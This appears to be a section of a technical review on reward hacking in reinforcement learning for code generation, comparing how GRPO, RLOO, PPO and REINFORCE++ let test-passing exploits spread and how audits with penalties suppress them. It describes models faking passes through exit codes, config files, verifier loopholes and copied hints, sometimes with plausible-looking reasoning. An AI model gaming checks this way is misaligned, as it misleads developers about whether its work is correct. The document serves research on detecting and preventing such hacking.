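*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward on ordinary coding tasks, using both GRPO and RLOO. Partial credit sped up early learning under GRPO. The effect was weaker under RLOO, which the paper tentatively attributes to RLOO not dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. The benefit did not last under either estimator. With RLOO, the final models solved 40.8 percent of problems on the first attempt with partial credit and 41.0 percent without it. The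 experiment measured correct programs rather than exploits, but the choice of estimator seems to have changed the early speed of learning and not the final result.

### Hacking under both RLOO and GRPO

Exploits that always pass can spread under either rule. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models with RLOO on tasks with deliberate loopholes in order to test a method for detecting hacking. In some mathematics tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In others, the verifier also accepted any negative number. In one coding task, the verifier accepted any program that contained the word "else".

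The models learned to use these loopholes, often while writing reasoning that looked legitimate. For example, one model solved a problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. The researchers repeated part of the work with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, which also learned to hack, and their detection score rose in the same way.

The researchers kept training each model until its reward exceeded that of a model trained without the loophole, which all but guaranteed hacking whenever it was possible. The experiment was not designed to compare RLOO with GRPO, and the researchers did not compare how quickly models reached that reward under each rule. The results are still evidence against any claim that either rule prevents exploits from spreading.

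They also made the disguised answer harder to use by replacing it with a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. The more steps the calculation needed, the longer the model took to exploit it. With a direct answer, the reward was nearly perfect within a few training steps, but even with three-step calculations it eventually came close to 1.

Models trained with the same estimator can hack in very different ways. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models with GRPO for 500 steps on hard programming problems. Before reinforcement learning, the models had read documents about the testing environment that described three ways to fake a pass. All four learned to hack. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test program early with a success code. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B most often used a configuration file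 that made failed tests look like passes, and the 7-billion-parameter version hacked later and less often. A comparison of estimators could therefore easily give different results on different models.

### How much the onset varies between seeds

Deng and colleagues used GRPO in all 325 of their coding runs, but the results show how large an estimator's effect would have to be to be detectable. In their main task, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but didn't show it the function. The model could pass by solving the problem or by writing its own run_tests().

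One experiment trained Qwen3-4B ten times with each of eight recipes, using a different seed each time. It then repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two halves and compared the median onsets of the halves. Both halves came from the same recipe, so any difference was due to chance.

| Recipe | Average difference between halves |
|---|---|
| Random prompt order, first version | 17% |
| Random prompt order, second version | 28% |
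| Most hacked prompts first | 27% |
| Most hacked prompts last | 45% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 40% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 22% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% |

The average difference between the two halves is 23.5 percent, or 27 percent without the lower learning rate recipe. The zero for that recipe probably doesn't mean that its runs were unusually consistent. If most of them never reached 0.5, their onset would count as the last training step, and the two halves would agree perfectly.

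These figures allow a rough estimate of the smallest detectable effect. If such differences follow a normal distribution, an average of 27 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 34 percent. With five runs per estimator, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 66 percent about one time in twenty. With ten runs per estimator, that threshold falls to about 45 percent. With one run of each, the later onset would have to be more than twice the earlier one for the difference to be detectable.

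The growth equations predict that, at the same learning rate, an exploit starting at 0.1 percent takes 2.6 times as long to become common under RLOO as under GRPO with groups of eight. A difference that large might be visible in single runs. But when the learning rates are matched on evenly split prompts, the predicted factor falls to 1.4. A 40 percent delay would be hard to distinguish from chance with ten runs per estimator, and an 80 percent chance of detecting it would require nearly 30. The difference in real training could be larger or smaller.

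Other choices can easily produce effects of this size. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to pick four prompt orders that should delay hacking, then trained real models on them. The onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four baseline orders, even though the prompts, model and estimator were the same. The lower learning rate, which probably kept most runs from reaching one half at all, was a little under half the usual one. A comparison of estimators that leaves prompt order or learning rate uncontrolled could attribute a doubling of the time to onset to the wrong cause.

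The effect of the number of rollouts per prompt is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts can make hacking start earlier, and they suggest that the model finds a rare exploit sooner when it samples more. But all these runs divided the advantage by the group standard deviation, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts also raises GRPO's advantage for the only passing rollout in a group from 3.9 to 7.9. Under RLOO, that advantage would not change. Repeating the runs without the division would separate the effect of extra sampling from that of the larger advantage.

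### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare PPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and GRPO at matched learning rates on one hackable coding task, although one may have been missed. Yao and colleagues counted hacks but did not correct for RLOO's larger advantages. The experiment by He and colleagues isolated the division, but used fractional rewards for images. *Wrong the Same Way* changed the sampling as well as the division when it switched to GRPO, and the REINFORCE++ paper did not count exploits. None of these experiments tested PPO's critic on an exploit that starts out rare.

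Such a comparison would be feasible with existing tools. The task by Deng and colleagues already labels every rollout automatically as correct, hacking or neither. Its reward would need to change to 1 for passing and 0 otherwise, to keep the scale of the reward from deciding the result. The current reward gives half a point for code that compiles and 3 more for passing. In their usual groups of 16, a lone pass among programs that compile would get an advantage of 3 under RLOO and 3.9 under GRPO, compared with 1 and 3.9 with the 0-or-1 reward.

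The comparison would need a moderate amount of compute. Ten runs of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took about 133 GPU-hours. At that rate, 28 runs for each of the four estimators would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, plus the time to train PPO's critic. Testing three learning rates for each estimator would bring the total to about 4,500 GPU-hours, half of what Deng and colleagues used for their 325 runs. Measuring endpoints as well as speed would require longer runs and could take considerably more compute.

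## Why no estimator can single out exploits, and how each one handles a penalty

PPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and GRPO all compute their updates from the model's responses and the verifier's rewards. Moya and colleagues prove that no method limited to this information can guarantee fewer exploits without also losing genuine solutions. A developer who wants that guarantee must add information about correctness, for example by checking some passing responses more strictly and penalizing any exploits found. The estimators handle this penalty differently, and GRPO can cancel most of it.

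### Swapping the labels

Suppose two kinds of program pass the tests for a function that returns the largest number in a list. Given an empty list, program A raises an error and program B returns zero. No test uses an empty list, so the verifier accepts both, although only one does what the users need. The proof compares two imaginary training runs.

1. In the first run, A is the genuine solution and B is the exploit. In the second run it is the other way round. Nothing else differs.
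2. Both runs start from the same model and use the same random choices, so they sample the same responses. The verifier accepts A and B in either case, so the rewards are the same too.
3. The same responses and rewards give the same advantages and the same update. The two runs therefore stay identical at every later step.
4. To reduce exploits without reducing genuine solutions, the first run must make B rarer without making A rarer. The second must make A rarer without making B rarer. The runs are identical, so at most one of them can succeed.

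Better logging doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the developer records every parameter, probability and gradient. Randomized methods don't help either. For the same reason, no monitor that sees only this record is guaranteed to detect whether exploits are present.

The proof applies to every estimator in this comparison. PPO's critic learns from the same rewards, and both standard deviations are computed from them. GRPO's update differs from the plain gradient of the pass rate by a correction that is also derived from the record.

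A KL penalty falls under it as well, since it limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues show that, with exact gradients and penalty strength β, the exploit rate can move from its starting value by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting pass rate. On the hard prompt this exceeds 1 unless β is above about one half, so at the usual strengths the bound does not rule out a complete takeover.

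### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes a fixed verifier, fixed prompts and a starting model that produces both kinds of passing response. It also assumes the verifier never rejects a correct response, but dropping that assumption only adds more cases that an estimator can't tell apart.

The most important assumption is that nothing rules out the swapped labels. A developer who knows that comparing the input with the test inputs is always cheating has already ruled out the swapped labels for that exploit. A critic initialized from human judgments might encode similar knowledge if those judgments reflect correctness.

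An estimator can also help in a particular case without any guarantee. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compute how small a change to the last layer of a learned reward model would reverse the sign of each response's advantage. They give less weight to responses whose sign is easy to reverse. They used this method to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, and a larger reward model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 21.0 percent when training used Dr. GRPO.

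The method relies on fragile signs often being wrong, which seems plausible for a learned reward model. It does not apply directly to unit tests, which have no last layer to perturb. Ono and colleagues also used the larger model's verdicts to choose every method's settings, and those verdicts are information about quality from outside the training record. With a very weak KL penalty, their method collapsed just as Dr. GRPO did.

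### Learning to copy a bad hint

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to turn six digits into a twelve-digit answer by replacing each digit with a pair according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint was an exploit that always passed.

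They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with groups of eight and no KL penalty. On test prompts, the pass rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The pass rate rose and correctness fell in all five seeds, and in five more that started from a different mixture.

The exploit was not rare in this experiment because it made up 56 percent of passing responses before GRPO began, so the rich-get-richer effect already favored it. Moya and colleagues varied that starting share in a simulation with exact gradients. Correctness rose throughout when the share was 10 percent, rose and then fell at 30 percent, and fell from the start at 50 percent. They ran only GRPO on the language model, so the experiment cannot show whether RLOO would have done better.

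### Penalizing a lone exploit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study how to add the missing information under GRPO. They audit some of the passing rollouts with a stricter check that takes more compute, such as the full test suite. If the audit finds an exploit, they lower that rollout's reward.

The usual group on the hard prompt has one exploit and seven failures. Giving the caught exploit a failure's reward of 0 makes all eight rewards equal, so the group contributes no gradient and nothing lowers the exploit's probability. A reward of −1 reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. The exploit's advantage goes from +2.65 to −2.65 under GRPO, and from +1 to −1 under RLOO.

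Under GRPO, a harsher penalty adds nothing in this group. Whether the reward is −1 or −1,000, the standard deviation grows in proportion and the advantage stays at −2.65. If audits catch the exploit with probability $q$ and give it a reward of $-P$, its average advantage is

$$\text{GRPO: } 2.65\,(1-2q),\qquad \text{RLOO: } (1-q)-qP.$$

Random audits must therefore catch more than half of such exploits before GRPO discourages them on average. With RLOO, catching 28 percent is enough if $P$ is above 2.6, and catching 10 percent is enough if $P$ is above 9. Dr. GRPO and PPO with λ = 1 have the same thresholds as RLOO.

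With groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* points out. The size of the penalty therefore drops out in every group.

### The cap on negative advantages

In larger groups with a mixture of rewards, the size of the penalty matters up to a point. Li and colleagues prove that no advantage under GRPO can be larger in magnitude than

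$$\frac{G-1}{\sqrt G}.$$

Deviations from the group mean add up to zero, so if one reward lies a distance $d$ below the mean, the other $G-1$ deviations must add up to $d$. The sum of all the squared deviations is then at least $d^2G/(G-1)$. Dividing by $G-1$ and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of at least $d\sqrt G/(G-1)$, and dividing $d$ by that gives the cap. For groups of eight it is 2.47. (With $G$ in the denominator of the variance, as in the formula used for GRPO so far, the cap is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65.)

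As the penalty on one caught exploit grows, that exploit's advantage approaches the negative cap. The advantage of every other rollout, including exploits the audit missed, approaches $+1/\sqrt G$, or 0.35 in a group of eight. If all eight rollouts use the exploit, catching one raises the advantages of the other seven from zero to 0.35.

This cap makes a standard correction for partial audits ineffective. If an audit checks each passing rollout with probability 0.28, a developer can divide the change in reward by 0.28 so that the average reward matches that of a full audit. Li and colleagues work through a group of eight with four exploits and four failures. A pass earns 1.2, and a well-formed failure earns 0.2. A full audit would lower each exploit's reward to −0.8, a change of −2. Dividing that change by 0.28 gives a caught exploit a reward of $1.2-2/0.28$, or about −5.94.

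The push on exploits is the sum of the exploits' advantages divided by eight. It averages +0.468 without an audit, −0.468 with a full audit and +0.016 with the scaled penalty. The breakdown by number of exploits caught shows how the penalty is distributed.

| Exploits caught | Probability | Push under GRPO | Push under Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.468 | +0.250 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.083 | −0.196 |
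| 2 | 24% | −0.212 | −0.643 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.330 | −1.089 |
| 4 | 1% | −0.468 | −1.536 |
| Average | | +0.016 | −0.250 |

When the audit catches one exploit, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.42, while the three that escaped still get +0.59 each. The penalties have to make up for the 27 percent of cases in which the audit catches nothing. They are too small to do so under GRPO but large enough under Dr. GRPO, where the average of −0.250 is exactly what a full audit would give.

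A training experiment matches the calculation. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, starting from a model that already used the exploit in a quarter of its rollouts. With the scaled penalty and no division by the standard deviation, exploits fell to 0.8 percent of rollouts in the last ten of 40 steps, compared with 19 percent with the division. Each figure comes from one seed, but this is one of the few direct tests of how the division affects a real exploit.

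The division does not always weaken random audits. On LeetCode problems, with a very heavy penalty and a 40 percent chance of an audit, hacking ended 32 to 39 points lower in two seeds when single rollouts were checked at random than when whole groups were. One caught exploit also shrinks the advantages of the other exploits in its group, so spreading heavy penalties over many groups can help.

### Repairs for GRPO

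One fix is to apply the $1/q$ scaling after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so that the cap no longer limits the scaled penalty. The trainer audits a whole group with probability $q$ and computes GRPO's advantages twice, with the original rewards and with the audited ones. It then adds the difference, divided by $q$, to the original advantages. In the group of four exploits and four failures, with $q=0.28$, each exploit gets about −5.7 when an audit happens and +0.94 when it doesn't. The average is −0.94, the same as with a full audit.

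Li and colleagues' main proposal is to look for exploits in groups with few passes, where GRPO reinforces them most. Their method audits whole groups, from fewest passes to most, until it has checked a fixed share of all passing rollouts. A caught exploit gets a reward as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it. On the hard prompt, the method would start with the groups that have one pass in eight, each of which needs one audit.

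They tested this on LeetCode problems with Qwen3-4B, again starting with exploits in about a quarter of rollouts and auditing a third of the passes.

| Audits | Exploit rate in the last ten of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single rollouts at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

The ranges cover three seeds. The targeted method also needed about half as many audits as the random ones, because there were fewer passing rollouts to check as exploits declined. The penalty was essential. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes but gave caught exploits the same reward as failures, with no added penalty, the exploit rate ended at 46 percent.

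The tests with smaller audit budgets fit the idea that GRPO largely ignores the size of a penalty. When only 10 percent of passes were audited, the targeted method failed, leaving exploits at 40 and 45 percent in two seeds. Lowering the reward for caught exploits from −2.5 to −11.5 suppressed exploits for about 15 steps before they returned. Multiplying the change in the advantages by 3.1, after GRPO's division by the standard deviation, reduced exploits to 0.04 percent. At the larger budget, even a reward of −0.25 was enough to suppress them. Each of the last three results comes from a single seed.

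Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe a related problem with penalties in general. When a penalty is part of the reward, both share one standard deviation, so raising the penalty also shrinks the reward's weight. They standardize the reward and the penalty separately, then combine them with adjustable weights. The cap doesn't limit these weights because they act after the division. Undetected exploits would still benefit when the audit catches another exploit in the same group. Girgis and colleagues tested the method on navigation, driving and mathematics, not on exploits.

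A correction can also bypass the advantages. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the direction in which exploits become more common, remove the part that would change the pass rate, and subtract the rest from GRPO's step. In their digit task, this raised correctness to 97.2 percent when they audited every passing response and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter. Li and colleagues adapted the method for the arithmetic puzzles because the original rule ruined their model within one step. Exploits rose to 65 percent with the adapted version, and they point out that GRPO's own step still rewards every exploit under this method. Because they changed the rule, the failure may not reflect the original design.

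### Full penalties and noisy updates

RLOO and Dr. GRPO get the average right without these repairs. Their advantages are sums and differences of rewards, so the average advantage depends only on the average rewards. Li and colleagues prove this for the group-mean rule, and it also holds for RLOO because the two differ by a constant factor. This result applies to the raw gradient, and gradient clipping and Adam can still distort the effect of a few very large penalties.

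Random audits make the scaled penalty noisy. In the group of four exploits and four failures, Dr. GRPO's average push of −0.25 has a standard deviation of about 0.40 from the randomness of the audit alone. When audits are rarer, the scaled penalty is larger and the noise increases.

That noise may explain a loss of accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles. Over three seeds, random audits with the scaled penalty and no division brought exploits below 1 percent, as the targeted method did, but the resulting models scored 6 to 12 points lower on new problems. The repair that scales after the division lost 8 to 11.5 points. A full audit has the same average update as that repair but no audit noise, and it stayed within about two points of the targeted method, so the average update did not cause the loss.

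The targeted method worked both with and without the division. In training, the version without it gave 4 to 11 points more correct responses, but it needed 5 to 11 percent more audits and produced longer responses. A developer who wants to use penalties can therefore drop the division to avoid the cap, or keep it and audit whole groups.

### Batch normalization and critics

Li and colleagues did not test REINFORCE++ or PPO, so the figures below are derivations from the formulas.

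If every group in a large batch has four exploits and four failures, the batch standard deviation in the group-mean version of REINFORCE++ is 0.5 without audits. The scaled penalties raise it to about 2.18 because they put a few rewards far below the rest.

| Average push on exploits | No audit | Random audits, scaled penalty | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.468 | +0.016 | −0.468 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
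| RLOO | +0.286 | −0.286 | −0.286 |
| REINFORCE++, group-mean version | +0.500 | −0.115 | −0.500 |

REINFORCE++ discourages the exploit, since all groups share the same divisor, but less than a quarter as strongly as it would with a full audit. In a mixed batch, the penalties would also shrink the advantages of genuine solutions on unrelated prompts.

When an exploit is the only pass in the sparse batch, an audit that catches it changes its advantage from about +30 to about −30, regardless of the penalty's size. As under GRPO, random audits would have to catch more than half of such exploits to make their average advantage negative.

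Hu and colleagues describe the group-mean version as PPO without a critic and with λ = γ = 1. Adding a critic changes how the penalty is distributed. Suppose the rewards are the same as before, half of the rollouts on a prompt choose the exploit 200 tokens before the end, the other half fail, and audits catch 28 percent of the exploits. The table gives the advantage of choosing the exploit, first with a critic trained before the audits began and then with one that has learned the audits' effect.

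| Critic | λ | Audit catches the exploit | Audit misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the audits | 1 | −6.64 | +0.50 |
| Has learned the average penalty | 1 | −5.64 | +1.50 |
| Trained before the audits | 0.95 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Has learned the average penalty | 0.95 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With λ = 1, the penalty has its full size and the same noise as under RLOO. With λ = 0.95, the penalty depends on the critic's prediction. A critic that has learned to recognize the exploit predicts the average reward of −0.8 as soon as the exploit begins, so the choice to exploit gets an advantage of −0.50 every time, even when the audit misses it. This would remove most of the audit noise if the critic recognizes the exploit, but measurements of real critics give reason to doubt that it does.

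Until the critic's value estimates reflect the penalty, PPO with λ = 0.95 keeps rewarding the choice to exploit, even in rollouts where the audit detects the exploit. Random audits would prolong this lag, because only some of the exploit rollouts would include the penalty.
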